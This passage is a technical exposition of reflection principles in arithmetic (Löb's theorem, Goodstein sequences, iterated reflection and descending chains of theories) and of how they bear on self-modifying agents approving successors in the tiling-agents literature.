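A designer might give the machine a rule of inference instead of a new axiom, letting it infer A once it has proved □A. If T is Σ1-sound, this rule produces no new theorems, because A is already a theorem whenever T proves □A. The rule can still save a lot of work. Weaver's machine, for example, could use it to reach its conclusion without writing out the astronomically long proof.

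Unlike the rule, the axiom □A → A can be used inside a supposition. If a machine has proved "if the helper reports a proof of A, then □A", the axiom lets it derive "if the helper reports a proof of A, then A". The rule does not allow this step, because the machine has not proved □A outright. A machine with only the rule can therefore open the valve once a report has come in and it has proved □A. But when it is deciding whether to install the helper, it cannot prove that opening the valve based on a report would be safe.

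The machine also cannot prove that its rule is harmless. The claim that the rule adds no theorems amounts to □□A → □A for every A. By Löb's theorem, applied to the sentence □A, T proves this implication only if it proves □A. When A is ⊥, T would have to prove its own inconsistency, which a Σ1-sound theory does not do. An agent can therefore have a habit of trusting its proofs that never leads it wrong, and still be unable to use the habit's reliability as a premise in its plans.

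### Goodstein sequences

A problem about whole numbers shows what uniform reflection adds. Kirby and Paris (1982), in *Accessible independence results for Peano Arithmetic*, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents the same way, and so on. For example, 266 is 2^8 + 2^3 + 2, which becomes 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2. They get the next term of the Goodstein sequence by replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1. For the term after that, they write the result in base 3 the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, and subtract 1, and the sequence continues like this. The two terms after 266 are about 10^38 and 10^616.

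The sequence that starts at 4 grows more slowly:

| Base | Term in that base | Value | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2^2 | 4 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | 26 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | 41 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 2·5² + 2·5 | 60 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | 83 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 2·7² + 7 + 4 | 109 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. The proof assigns each term an ordinal, shown in the last column of the table. Ordinals extend the counting numbers: ω comes after all the finite numbers, then ω + 1, and much later ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The ordinal ε0 is the first one above every such tower. *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) explains that two of these expressions compare in the same way as two numbers written in the same large base. Changing the base leaves the ordinal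 unchanged, and subtracting 1 lowers it. A strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals cannot go on forever, so the terms must reach 0.

For the sequence from 4, we can work out by hand how long this takes. From base 3 on, each term has the form a·b² + c·b + d, where b is the base. When d reaches 0 at base b, the next step lowers c by 1 and resets d to b. Then d falls by 1 per step and reaches 0 again at base 2b + 1. Thus b + 1 doubles each time c falls by 1. It goes from 6 to 12 to 24, at which point the term is 2·23². The next step lowers a to 1 and sets both c and d to 23, and 24 more doublings pass before both are 0 again. In general, if N stands for b + 1, then lowering a by 1 and using up c and d takes N to N·2^N. This happens twice:

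24 → 24·2^24 = 402,653,184 → 402,653,184·2^402,653,184 = 3·2^402,653,211.

The sequence therefore first reaches 0 at step 3·2^402,653,211 − 3, as Kirby and Paris report. That number has more than 121 million digits.

Let G(m) be the sentence "the Goodstein sequence from m reaches 0". For each particular m, G(m) is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it. The proof does not have to go through the whole sequence. For example, the argument just given is in effect a short proof of G(4) by induction.

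PA also proves ∀m □G(ṁ), the statement that PA proves every instance of G. The proof uses a method due to Gerhard Gentzen. To prove by induction that all ordinals up to some point have a property P, let P′(α) mean "for every β, if P holds of everything below β, then P holds of everything below β + ω^α". If P holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then the same is true of P′. If P′ holds of every ordinal up to α, then P holds of every ordinal below ω^α. Each use of the method adds a level to the tower of exponents, so enough uses will cover the ordinal for any given m. The method is mechanical, and PA can prove that it always produces a proof.

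The formulas in these proofs become more complex as m grows, but a single proof of ∀m G(m) can use only finitely many induction axioms. Kirby and Paris showed that no such proof exists in PA. They also showed that induction for Σk formulas is enough for starting values below a tower of exponents whose height depends on k, but not enough one level higher. Rathjen describes a later proof by E. A. Cichon that uses growth rates. A function computed from the lengths of Goodstein sequences eventually exceeds every function that PA proves to be defined everywhere.

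Uniform reflection for Σ1 sentences supplies the missing step:

1. PA proves ∀m □G(ṁ).
2. The reflection axiom gives ∀m (□G(ṁ) → G(m)).
3. Therefore ∀m G(m).

Local reflection gives only □G(0) → G(0), □G(1) → G(1) and so on, all of which PA already proves. The rule "having proved □A, infer A" also gives only the separate theorems G(0), G(1), …. An extended rule, "having proved ∀x □A(ẋ), infer ∀x A(x)", would give ∀x G(x). So the result that a reflection rule adds nothing to a Σ1-sound theory holds only for the rule that applies to one sentence at a time.

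Taranovsky (2006) noted on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list that Goodstein's theorem is equivalent to the Σ1-soundness of PA, even over a weaker base theory. According to *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024), the same equivalence holds over PA when the base in the Goodstein sequence may grow by any primitive recursive rule, roughly one that a program can compute using only loops whose lengths are set in advance. *A uniform characterization of Σ1-reflection over the fragments of Peano arithmetic* (Freund, 2015) gives a similar result for each fragment IΣn with n at least 2, where uniform Σ1 reflection is equivalent to the claim that a particular fast-growing function always has a value. An agent that accepts Σ1 reflection for its theory therefore also accepts that certain extremely long computations finish.

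### Repeating the step

Write T+1 for T together with RFN(T). By Löb's theorem, T+1 does not prove reflection for itself unless it is inconsistent, so a designer who wants that as well must add it. This gives a sequence:

- T+0 is T.
- T+(n+1) is T+n together with RFN(T+n).
- T+ω has all the axioms of T, T+1, T+2 and so on.

Each theory in the sequence proves reflection for the earlier ones. If T is sound, so are the others, because each step adds only true axioms. T+ω proves reflection for every T+n but not for itself, even though every theorem of T+ω is a theorem of some T+n. The next theory is T+ω+1, and the construction can continue through larger ordinals.

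To construct T+ω+1, the designer has to choose a formula that picks out the axioms of T+ω, since stating reflection for T+ω in arithmetic requires one. Different formulas can pick out the same axioms, and T may be unable to prove that they do. The formula depends on the notation, the program or code that represents the ordinal.

This freedom lets us use reflection to prove any true Π1 sentence. Let π be such a sentence, "every number passes the check". We can describe the axioms of T+ω as follows: "x is an axiom of some T+n, or x is the sentence '0 = 1' and some number fails the check". Since π is true, the second clause adds nothing, and the description picks out exactly the right axioms. Adding reflection for T+ω under this description gives a new theory, which proves that T+ω, so described, does not prove 0 = 1. But T proves that if some number fails the check, 0 = 1 is an axiom. The new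 theory therefore proves π, however hard π is to prove in other ways.

Alan Turing used this idea in 1939, hiding the condition in the notation for the ordinal. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, state the result for local reflection, where every true Π1 sentence has a notation for ω+1 along which PA, strengthened step by step, proves it. Turing did not think the result could be used to discover truths, and Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, quotes his remark that the theorem "as usual is of no value". Turing's theorem would yield a proof of Fermat's last theorem, for example, but only by assuming Fermat's theorem in the choice of notation.

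Turing also conjectured that iterated local reflection proves every true sentence of arithmetic. Feferman refuted this in 1962. Goodstein's theorem is a counterexample. Everything that a round of local reflection adds follows from the previous theory together with the true Π1 sentences, so iteration proves nothing beyond what PA proves with those sentences. Goodstein's theorem implies that PA is Σ1-sound, which PA cannot prove even with those sentences.

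However, Feferman proved that Turing's conjecture is correct for uniform reflection. Every true arithmetical sentence is a theorem of some theory in a progression that starts from PA, and ordinals up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)) are enough. Pakhomov and colleagues have since found much smaller ordinals for progressions along arbitrary computable orderings. Every true Π3 sentence is provable along some ordering of type ω+1. More generally, every true Π2n+1 sentence is provable along some ordering of type ω^n + 1, but some true Π2n sentence cannot be proved along any ordering of type ω^n or less.

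Feferman's proof also encodes truths in the notations, though in a more intricate way. There is even a single path through the notations along which the theories together prove every arithmetical truth. But as Walsh explains, identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths themselves.

If a designer fixes a natural notation in advance, the number of steps is some guide to a theory's strength. Walsh reports that, measured in consistency statements added to a weak base theory, PA has length ε0 and PA + Con(PA) has length ε0·2. But nobody has a precise definition of "natural", so a designer who is offered a theory to adopt can't rely on a label such as "T+ω+1" alone. The soundness of T supports the offered theory only if the description of its axioms is correct. If π had been false in the trick above, the same construction would have produced an inconsistent theory.

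### What an adopted principle costs

Reflection axioms for a sound theory are true, so adding them keeps it sound. Adding them to an unsound theory can make it inconsistent. Let U be PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent despite its false axiom. An agent that reasons in U and acts only on proofs of Π1 sentences, such as "the program never issues a forbidden command", will rely only on true sentences. But U also proves □⊥, where □ means provability in U. Reflection for U adds the axiom □⊥ → ⊥, so the extended theory proves ⊥.

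The enlarged theory proves every sentence, including both "opening is safe" and "opening is unsafe", so the agent can justify any action. Reflection for Π1 sentences is enough to cause this, because its instance □⊥ → ⊥ is Con(U). Restricting the new axiom to proofs in PA does not help, since Con(PA) contradicts U. The rule also produces a contradiction, because U proves □⊥ and the rule then infers ⊥.

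However, a theory does not have to be fully sound to stay consistent when a reflection principle is added to it. Each result so far gives a sufficient assumption about T.

| Principle added to T | Assumption that guarantees no contradiction |
|---|---|
| Reflection for Π1 sentences, or Con(T) | Σ1-soundness |
| Local reflection for all sentences | Σ1-soundness |
| Uniform reflection for Σ1 sentences | Σ2-soundness |
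| Uniform reflection for all formulas | ω-consistency |

In the rows that require Σ1-soundness, every added axiom follows from T and true Π1 sentences, and a Σ1-sound theory is consistent with all true Π1 sentences. Uniform Σ1 reflection is a true Π2 sentence if T is Σ1-sound, and a Σ2-sound theory is consistent with all true Π2 sentences. The last row follows from Smoryński's theorem. The local and uniform schemes differ for the theory PA + "PA proves some false Σ1 sentence". This theory remains consistent with every local reflection axiom added, because it is Σ1-sound, but uniform reflection for Σ1 sentences alone makes it inconsistent.

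Σ1-soundness is a stronger assumption than local reflection requires. Kolmakov cites the result that T + Rfn(T) is consistent if and only if T remains consistent after adding Con(T), then the consistency of the resulting theory, and so on through all finite stages. A designer willing to add all of those consistency statements therefore runs no further risk of contradiction by adopting local reflection for every sentence.

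## Approving a successor that acts on its own proofs

Until now the valve machine has controlled the valve itself and used its helper only to find proofs. Suppose it can instead install a new controller that will choose valve settings based on its own proofs. The valve machine is then a parent deciding whether to approve a successor. Weaver points out that this is harder than using a helper. The machine has to accept in advance every judgement the controller might reach, whereas acting on a helper's report requires it to accept only one judgement that the helper has already reached.

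Weaver adds that a designer can avoid the difficulty by letting the second machine think but not act. In a program that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some parts of the code off limits. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft concerns agents whose successors do act and build successors of their own. The post that announced the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, argues that these agents should rely on something like proof instead of statistical tests, because small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite carried an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster, a thousand rewrites would carry a risk of about 63%. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk. The post also concedes that first-order logic is a poor fit for most real environments and that a realistic AI would work very differently.

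### The parent's argument

In the draft's model, an agent has a goal and may take an action only after proving that the action will achieve the goal or leave things undisturbed. Parent and successor both follow this rule. The parent reasons in T and the successor in a theory T′, which may or may not be the same as T. Let □′ stand for provability in T′, and let

- B be "the parent installs the successor",
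- D(b) be "the successor takes action b",
- OK be "the goal comes about or things stay undisturbed",
- S(b) be D(b) → OK.

The successor must prove S(b) before it takes action b, and the parent must prove B → OK before it installs the successor. The parent can prove B → OK as follows.

| Line | What the parent proves in T | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B → ∀b (D(b) → □′S(ḃ)) | The successor's code lets it act only on a proof in T′ |
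| 2 | ∀b (□′S(ḃ) → S(b)) | **Soundness axiom for T′** |
| 3 | B → ∀b (D(b) → S(b)) | Logic, from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | B → ∀b (D(b) → OK) | Logic, from 3, since S(b) is D(b) → OK |
| 5 | B → (if the successor takes no action, then OK) | The plant stays undisturbed if the successor leaves it alone |
| 6 | B → OK | Logic, from 4 and 5 |

The parent gets line 1 by reading the successor's code and line 5 from what it knows about the plant. Only line 2, an instance of uniform reflection for T′, needs an assumption about the soundness of a theory. If the controller has a fixed list of 100 valve settings, the parent can replace line 2 with 100 local reflection axioms, one for each setting. If the controller may also write and run programs of any length, there are infinitely many possible actions, so the parent needs the uniform version.

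Line 1 does not require the parent to understand how the successor finds its proofs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, make this explicit by dividing the agent into two parts. A "suggester", which may be very clever and nobody fully trusts, proposes an action and a proof. A simple verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes a default action if the proof is invalid. The parent only has to read the verifier's code.

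Their agents maximise expected utility instead of pursuing a single goal, so an agent may take an action if it has proved that the action's expected utility is at least that of the default. To approve a successor, the parent has to prove two claims about the environment: how its own expected utility depends on what the successor does, and that the successor's default actions would do at least as well as the parent's default. The only other assumption is uniform reflection for T′, so switching from goals to utilities doesn't remove the need for line 2.

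### Why the parent does not simulate the successor

The parent could avoid line 2 if it knew exactly what the successor would do. For example, it might run the successor's code in advance and see it choose setting 12 based on a particular proof. If both machines reason in T, the parent could then check that proof and derive S(12) itself.

But a parent that does this has done all the successor's work and gains little by installing it. Often it can't do the work anyway, because the controller will respond to pressure readings that don't exist yet. The parent must therefore make general claims about the successor's actions, such as "every action it takes will be one it has proved safe". *Vingean reflection* describes this as a rule that agents should mention a successor's actions only inside quantifiers. It compares the parent's position to that of the programmers of the chess computer Deep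 Blue, who couldn't predict its moves against Garry Kasparov but could expect it to play to win because they knew how it searched through possible games.

### The Löbian obstacle

Now let T′ be T. For each action b, line 2 implies □S(b) → S(b), and by Löb's theorem T proves this only if it proves S(b). The parent would therefore have to prove, for every action open to the successor, that it would turn out well, even opening the valve fully at peak pressure. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, T would have to prove that no action is worse than the successor's default action.

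S(b) would also be true if the successor never took action b, but a consistent T cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in T. The parent therefore cannot use T to rule out opening the valve fully by proving that T has no proof that this is safe. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so such a proof would also prove Con(T). If the successor's search has a limit, the parent can rule out an action by running the search to the end, but then it is simulating the successor again.

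A designer could use the diagonal lemma to write a theory that includes line 2 as an axiom about itself. That theory is inconsistent by Löb's theorem, so an agent that used it could justify installing any successor, including one that ignored proofs.

Fallenstein and Soares find the same obstacle in Gödel machines, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. A Gödel machine cannot use the argument above to approve another Gödel machine with the same theory. It also has trouble proving that any rewrite is strictly better than waiting, because it will still be a Gödel machine after waiting and cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent. With an inconsistent theory, it might accept any plan its search happened to produce, including the best possible one.

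Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving the code unchanged as an action that produces a successor identical to the parent. The obstacle therefore also affects agents that never rewrite themselves. A valve machine that plans to keep its code unchanged and act on tomorrow's proofs cannot use this argument to show that tomorrow's actions will be safe.

The LessWrong post *Escaping the Loebian obstacle* objects that any agent that relies on a logic L must already believe that L is sound, even though it cannot prove this in L, so it could also trust proofs in L that other agents find. A commenter replied that such an agent is in effect using a larger system, L′, which is L plus the belief that L is sound. It can trust agents that use L, but not agents that use L′, including copies of itself. The post's author answered that a subordinate needs no such beliefs as long as it produces valid proofs in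 L. That is a good answer for helpers, and for successors that the agent is willing to restrict to L, but it does not allow the agent to approve a successor that also uses L′.

### A finite chain of weaker theories

Adding the extra belief to T as axioms gives T+1, the first theory on the ladder T+1, T+2, T+3, … described earlier. Each theory on the ladder proves reflection for the ones before it, so a parent can prove line 2 if its successor uses an earlier theory than the parent does.

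Suppose the valve machine reasons in T+3. It can install a controller that reasons in T+2, because T+3 has line 2 as an axiom when T′ is T+2. The new controller may later want to replace itself, and the valve machine doesn't have to examine that replacement in advance. Installing a replacement is just another action b, which the controller may take only after proving S(b) in T+2, and line 2 covers every action. The chain then continues:

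| Agent | Reasons in | Can approve a successor that reasons in |
|---|---|---|
| Valve machine | T+3 | T+2, T+1 or T |
| First controller | T+2 | T+1 or T |
| Second controller | T+1 | T |
| Third controller | T | Nothing as strong as T |

The third controller can still set the valve. If T is PA, it can also approve a successor that uses only a fragment such as IΣ5, because PA proves reflection for each of these fragments. But it cannot approve one that uses the base theory the designer chose. Each controller can also prove less than the one before it. If T is PA, the second controller can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but the third cannot, so it cannot take any action whose justification depends on that theorem.

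A chain of successors that starts at an infinite ordinal is still finite. A parent that reasons in T+ω can approve a successor at T+n for any finite n, but if it approves one at T+1,000,000, at most a million further handovers can follow. A parent at T+(ω+1) can first approve a successor at T+ω, which can then approve one at any T+n. In general, each handover lowers the ordinal, and no sequence of ordinals decreases forever.

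Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts seven levels above the set theory ZFC and can therefore rewrite itself seven times. They do not find this solution satisfactory. An agent can never approve an exact copy of itself, and two agents at the same level cannot approve each other. The limit on the number of rewrites matters less in practice, since an agent that started at level 10^12 and rewrote itself every second would last for more than 30,000 years.

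An example in Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013) also shows why we might want something to decrease along the chain. A mathematician accepts a surprising theorem because her thesis advisor has proved it. The advisor's proof is that her own advisor had proved it, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone has checked that the previous advisor uses the same formal system and states only theorems, yet nobody has proved the theorem directly. If each advisor had to use a weaker system than her student, the chain would have to end with somebody who had proved it directly. Fallenstein suggests that any satisfactory solution will need some quantity that decreases in this way, though it need not be the strength of the theory.

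### Goals that need only consistency

With the ladder T+1, T+2, …, the parent has reflection for every formula, but line 2 uses it only for S(b). The soundness the parent needs therefore depends on the form of S(b), which depends on the goal. To compare goals, assume that mechanical checks settle whether the successor takes action b and whether things stay undisturbed. Then S(b) has the same form as the goal.

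If the goal is "the pressure never exceeds 80", S(b) is Π1, and the parent needs to prove only that T′ is consistent, since consistency is equivalent to reflection for Π1 sentences. Suppose T′ proved S(12), but setting 12 took the pressure past 80 at step 5,000. T′ could also prove this by calculation, so it would be inconsistent. The argument requires that a program can calculate the plant's behaviour. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) applies the equivalence to successors and gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of such a goal, assuming the world is computable.

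If the goal is "the pressure eventually returns to normal", S(b) is Σ1, and consistency is not enough. For example, let the parent reason in PA + Con(PA) and the successor in PA + ¬Con(PA). The parent can prove that the successor's theory is consistent, because PA proves Gödel's second theorem in the form "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove Con(PA)". Suppose the successor can set a relief pump to start when the earlier program that searches for a contradiction in PA halts. The successor's theory wrongly proves that the program will halt, so the successor connects the pump to it, and the pressure never returns to normal.

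The same parent could safely install the same successor if the goal were to keep the pressure below 80. The successor would still hold a false belief about PA, but every Π1 sentence it proved would be true, and the parent can prove this.

A parent that reasons in PA + Con(PA) cannot approve the successor for the Σ1 goal, even if the successor reasons in PA. The parent would have to trust PA about the pump, which means accepting that if PA proves its own inconsistency, then PA is inconsistent. Together with Con(PA), this implies that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, so PA + Con(PA) is consistent. The parent cannot prove this because PA + Con(PA) is its own theory. For Σ1 goals, the parent needs uniform reflection for Σ1 sentences, which states that T′ is Σ1-sound. This also covers Π2 goals such as "every request gets an answer".

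The designer, who judges the chain from outside, has to make only one assumption about the first parent's theory, T. For Π1 goals, the designer assumes that T is consistent. If T proves Con(T′), where T′ is the successor's theory, then T′ really is consistent, because a consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence. The same reasoning applies to each later successor. For Σ1 goals, the designer has to assume that T is Σ1-sound. The statement that T′ is Σ1-sound is Π2, and a Σ1-sound theory proves no false Π2 sentence, so Σ1-soundness passes down the chain in the same way.

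None of this removes the Löbian obstacle, since T does not prove even its own consistency. But a designer who can express the goal as a Π1 sentence can use a ladder of consistency statements instead of full reflection. Adding a deadline, as before, achieves this for the pump. Fallenstein and Soares show that discounting does something similar for an agent that compares total utility over an unlimited future. Let u0, u1, u2, … be the expected utilities at each time step if the agent takes the action, and v0, v1, v2, … the expected utilities if it takes the default. All of them lie between 0 and 1, and the weights γ0, γ1, γ2, … have a finite sum. The action is at least as good as the default exactly when, for all m and n,

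γ0·u0 + … + γm·um + (γm+1 + γm+2 + …) ≥ γ0·v0 + … + γn·vn.

The left side gives the action the highest possible utility at every step after m, and the right side gives the default no utility after n. If the utilities, the weights and the sum of all the weights are rational numbers that a program can calculate, a program can also check each case, so the whole claim is Π1.

The claim that an action is strictly better than the default is instead Σ1, because it means that at some step the action is ahead by more than all the remaining weights combined. Consistency is therefore enough to trust a theory's proof that a rewrite does no harm, but not its proof that the rewrite is an improvement.

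### Tests for an agent that trusts itself

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted more than a way to approve one successor, and their draft proposed tests for an agent that trusts its own reasoning. Weaver adapted and extended these tests in a paper of his own. In *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose workshops produced much of this work, describes Weaver's paper as a response to the draft.

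**Indefinite succession.** An agent should be able to approve a successor that can approve another, and so on without end, while every theory in the chain stays above some fixed level of strength. The ladder fails this test, though other constructions produce infinite chains. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call agents that approve successors like themselves "tiling" agents. Under the more general definition in *Seeking collaborators*, a later research proposal, a set of properties tiles if an agent and a successor that both have them will never modify them away.

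If an agent finds a machine in its environment and establishes that the machine proves theorems in T correctly, the agent should be able to use those theorems. The valve machine cannot do this with its helper.

**Trust on seeing its own code.** An agent that reads its own code and verifies that the code accepts only correct proofs in T should be able to rely on whatever it will prove. It has the same difficulty as in the previous test, because it learns only that its future conclusions will be provable. For single sentences, a designer can solve this in both tests by letting a proof of □A license whatever a proof of A licenses. Weaver shows that this change is not enough for the two remaining tests.

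**From "each case is provable" to "all cases hold".** Whenever T proves ∀n □A(ṅ), it should also prove ∀n A(n). Goodstein's theorem already shows that PA fails this test. Weaver proves that every consistent theory fails it if the theory contains PA and an algorithm can recognise its axioms. Let A(g) be the sentence "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". The following argument can be carried out within T:

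1. Take any number g. Either g codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T or it does not.
2. If it does not, a finite calculation shows this, so T proves A(g).
3. If it does, T is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including A(g).
4. In both cases T proves A(g). Therefore ∀g □A(ġ).

If T passed the test, it would also prove ∀g A(g). But that sentence is Con(T), and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent T does not prove it.

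Stronger assumptions about T do not help, because the proof applies even if T is sound. For single sentences, however, if T is Σ1-sound and proves □A, it also proves A. A designer also cannot solve the problem by adding the missing conclusions as axioms, because the enlarged theory has its own provability predicate, and Weaver's argument applies to that predicate too.

**Acting on "A or A is provable".** If A licenses an action, then a proof of A ∨ □A should license it too, since either A is true or it is provable and hence presumably true. Weaver credits this version of the test to Cameron Freer. T proves Con(T) ∨ □Con(T), because if T is inconsistent it proves everything, including Con(T). But if T is Σ1-sound, it proves neither Con(T) nor □Con(T), nor Con(T) with any larger number of boxes in front. An agent whose licence is Con(T) therefore cannot act, even if its designer lets it accept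 any of these sentences instead.

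## Endless chains of successors and which assumptions survive them

Each handover on the ladder T+1, T+2, T+3, … uses up a level, so the line of successors has to end. A designer could try to avoid this by numbering the theories in the other direction. Agent 0 reasons in a theory N(0) whose axioms state that N(1) is sound. Agent 1 reasons in N(1), whose axioms state that N(2) is sound, and so on. Every parent would then have the reflection axioms it needs to approve its successor, and the chain would have no last theory.

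### The simple chain

Let N(n) be PA together with the axioms

∀x (□ₙ₊₁φ(ẋ) → φ(x)),

one for each formula φ, where □ₙ₊₁ stands for provability in N(n+1). These theories are all inconsistent. To see why, let D be the sentence "every theory in the chain is inconsistent", and reason in PA:

1. Suppose PA proves D.
2. Every N(n) contains PA, so N(n) proves that N(n+1) is inconsistent.
3. Every N(n) also proves that N(n+1) is consistent, because reflection for ⊥ is one of its axioms.
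4. Therefore every N(n) is inconsistent, which is D.

PA therefore proves "if PA proves D, then D", so by Löb's theorem it proves D. Since PA is sound, D is true. The argument uses reflection only for ⊥, so the chain would still be inconsistent if each theory stated only that the next one is consistent.

The definition of N(n) is circular, since it refers to N(n+1), which refers to N(n+2), and so on without end. At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein proved that such a definition nevertheless determines exactly one sequence of theories. Stiennon wrote up the proof in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*. The diagonal lemma shows that at least one such sequence exists, because it can define provability in all the theories at once.

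Löb's theorem shows that only one sequence of theories fits the definition. Suppose that U(0), U(1), … and V(0), V(1), … both fit it, and let E be the claim that U(n) and V(n) have the same theorems for every n. We argue in PA, assuming that PA proves E. Each U(n) contains PA, so it also proves E. U(n) therefore proves its own axioms with "provable in U(n+1)" replaced by "provable in V(n+1)", and these include all the axioms of V(n). The same argument works with U and V swapped, so E follows. By Löb's theorem, PA proves E.

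This gives Stiennon a second proof that the simple chain is inconsistent. If N(n+1) proves every sentence, and PA can verify this, then the reflection axioms of N(n) yield every sentence too. A sequence of inconsistent theories therefore fits the definition, and no other sequence does. Gödel's second theorem follows in the same way, because an inconsistent theory fits the definition "T is T plus Con(T)".

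### Herreshoff's conditional chain

Herreshoff's repair, which appeared in the 2013 draft, adds a condition to each reflection axiom. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is the set theory ZFC without the axiom of choice. H(n) is PA together with the axioms

ψ(n) → ∀x (□ₙ₊₁φ(ẋ) → φ(x)),

where □ₙ₊₁ now stands for provability in H(n+1). If ZF is consistent, the condition makes no difference at any particular step. For example, PA proves ψ(12) by calculation, so H(12) proves full uniform reflection for H(13). But the claim that ψ(n) holds for every n is Con(ZF), which PA does not prove. PA therefore cannot carry out step 3 of the argument against the simple chain, which needs every theory in the chain to prove that the next is consistent.

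Visser studied such chains in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* (1988), which predates the agent literature, as examples of claims about provability that have no foundation. A designer who builds T+1, T+2, … starts from a theory that she already accepts. In a descending chain, each theory relies on the next, and Visser calls the theories "thoroughly ungrounded". Łełyk and Walsh give a version of Visser's construction that is nearly identical to Herreshoff's, in which theory n has its reflection axioms only if no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF.

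Jacob Hilton proved that the conditional chain is consistent if ZF is. He works inside ZF and supposes that ZF is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest code of a contradiction. PA refutes ψ(n) by calculation, so the conditional axioms of H(n) hold trivially, and H(n) proves the same theorems as PA. Since ψ(n−1) is true, H(n−1) is PA plus reflection for PA, which is PA+1 on the ladder. H(n−2) is then PA+2, and so on down to H(0), which is PA+n. ZF proves that every theory on this ladder is consistent. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then H(0) is consistent", which is equivalent to "if H(0) is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

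We can now argue outside ZF that if ZF is consistent, H(0) is too. If H(0) were inconsistent, "H(0) is inconsistent" would be a true Σ1 sentence, so ZF would prove it and hence prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. The later theories must also be consistent, because if H(n+1) were inconsistent, H(n) would prove both that H(n+1) is inconsistent and, by reflection, that it is consistent.

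However, the theories are not sound. Let I be the Σ1 sentence "ZF is inconsistent", and let θ be "every H(n) proves I". Reason in PA again:

1. Suppose PA proves θ. Then every H(n) proves that H(n+1) proves I.
2. By its reflection axiom for I, H(n) therefore proves ψ(n) → I.
3. H(n) also proves ¬ψ(n) → I, because if n codes a contradiction in ZF, then ZF is inconsistent.
4. Therefore every H(n) proves I, which is θ.

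By Löb's theorem, PA proves θ, so θ is true. H(0) and all its successors prove that ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, these theories are also consistent, but they all prove the same false Σ1 sentence. The derivation uses reflection for only one sentence, I, so restricting the axioms to Σ1 sentences would not prevent it.

### What an agent in the conditional chain believes

If ZF is consistent, H(0) is neither Σ1-sound nor ω-consistent, just like PA + ¬Con(PA). An agent that reasons in H(0) can prove that a program searching for a contradiction in ZF will halt, although the program runs forever.

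Suppose the valve machine reasons in H(0), and its goal is for the pressure to eventually return to normal. It can install a controller that reasons in H(1) because H(0) proves reflection for H(1), and it does so. The controller proves in H(1) that the program will halt, so it sets the relief pump to start when that happens, but the pump never starts. Unlike in the earlier example with PA + ¬Con(PA), the parent shares its successor's false belief about the pump, so it can prove in advance that this use of the pump is safe.

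The agent also has a false belief about its own successors. Since H(0) proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, it proves that some H(n) has the same theorems as PA. Agent n would then be unable to approve a successor that reasons in PA or anything stronger. So agent 0 can prove that the chain of approvals will end, even though every agent can in fact approve the next one. For any particular number of handovers, it can also prove that the chain lasts longer. The agent therefore believes it is at some level of the earlier finite hierarchy, but it cannot name the level. In a nonstandard model of H(0), the smallest code of a contradiction in ZF is a nonstandard number, and H(0) appears to be that many levels above PA.

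None of this harms an agent with a Π1 goal, for which the consistency of H(0) is enough.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claimed that the theories in this chain can also handle quantified belief, which would let them pass from "each case is provable" to "all cases hold". Weaver proved that no consistent theory containing PA can do this if an algorithm can recognise its axioms, and his result applies directly to H(0). However, an agent using H(0) can draw general conclusions from provability in H(1), its successor's theory. If H(0) proves ∀x □₁φ(ẋ), then it can derive ∀x φ(x) by reflection. For example, H(0) proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, because it proves that PA, and hence H(1), proves each case.

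The forum post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* tries the same construction with truth in place of provability. Each language in an endless sequence has a truth predicate that applies to sentences of the later languages, and the same condition on ZFC protects each use of it. The result is again unsound, because of Yablo's paradox, an endless list of sentences, each of which states that all the later ones are false. If sentence n were true, sentence n+1 would be false. But all the sentences after n+1 would also be false, which is what sentence n+1 states, so it would be true. The theory therefore proves that each sentence is false. But if they were all false, each of them would be true, so at least one of these theorems is wrong.

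### Sound theories that prove each other consistent

At the same 2013 workshop, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found a chain of sound theories by reducing what each one states about the next. In Fallenstein's note, the theory F(n) is PA with one additional axiom:

ψ(n) → Con(F(n+1)).

The note uses ZFC in the condition. This makes no difference here, because ZFC is consistent exactly when ZF is. Hilton's argument carries over with one change. If ZFC were inconsistent and n were the smallest code of a contradiction, then F(n) would be equivalent to PA, F(n−1) to PA + Con(PA), and so on up to F(0). ZFC proves that all of these are consistent, so if ZFC is consistent, every F(n) is too.

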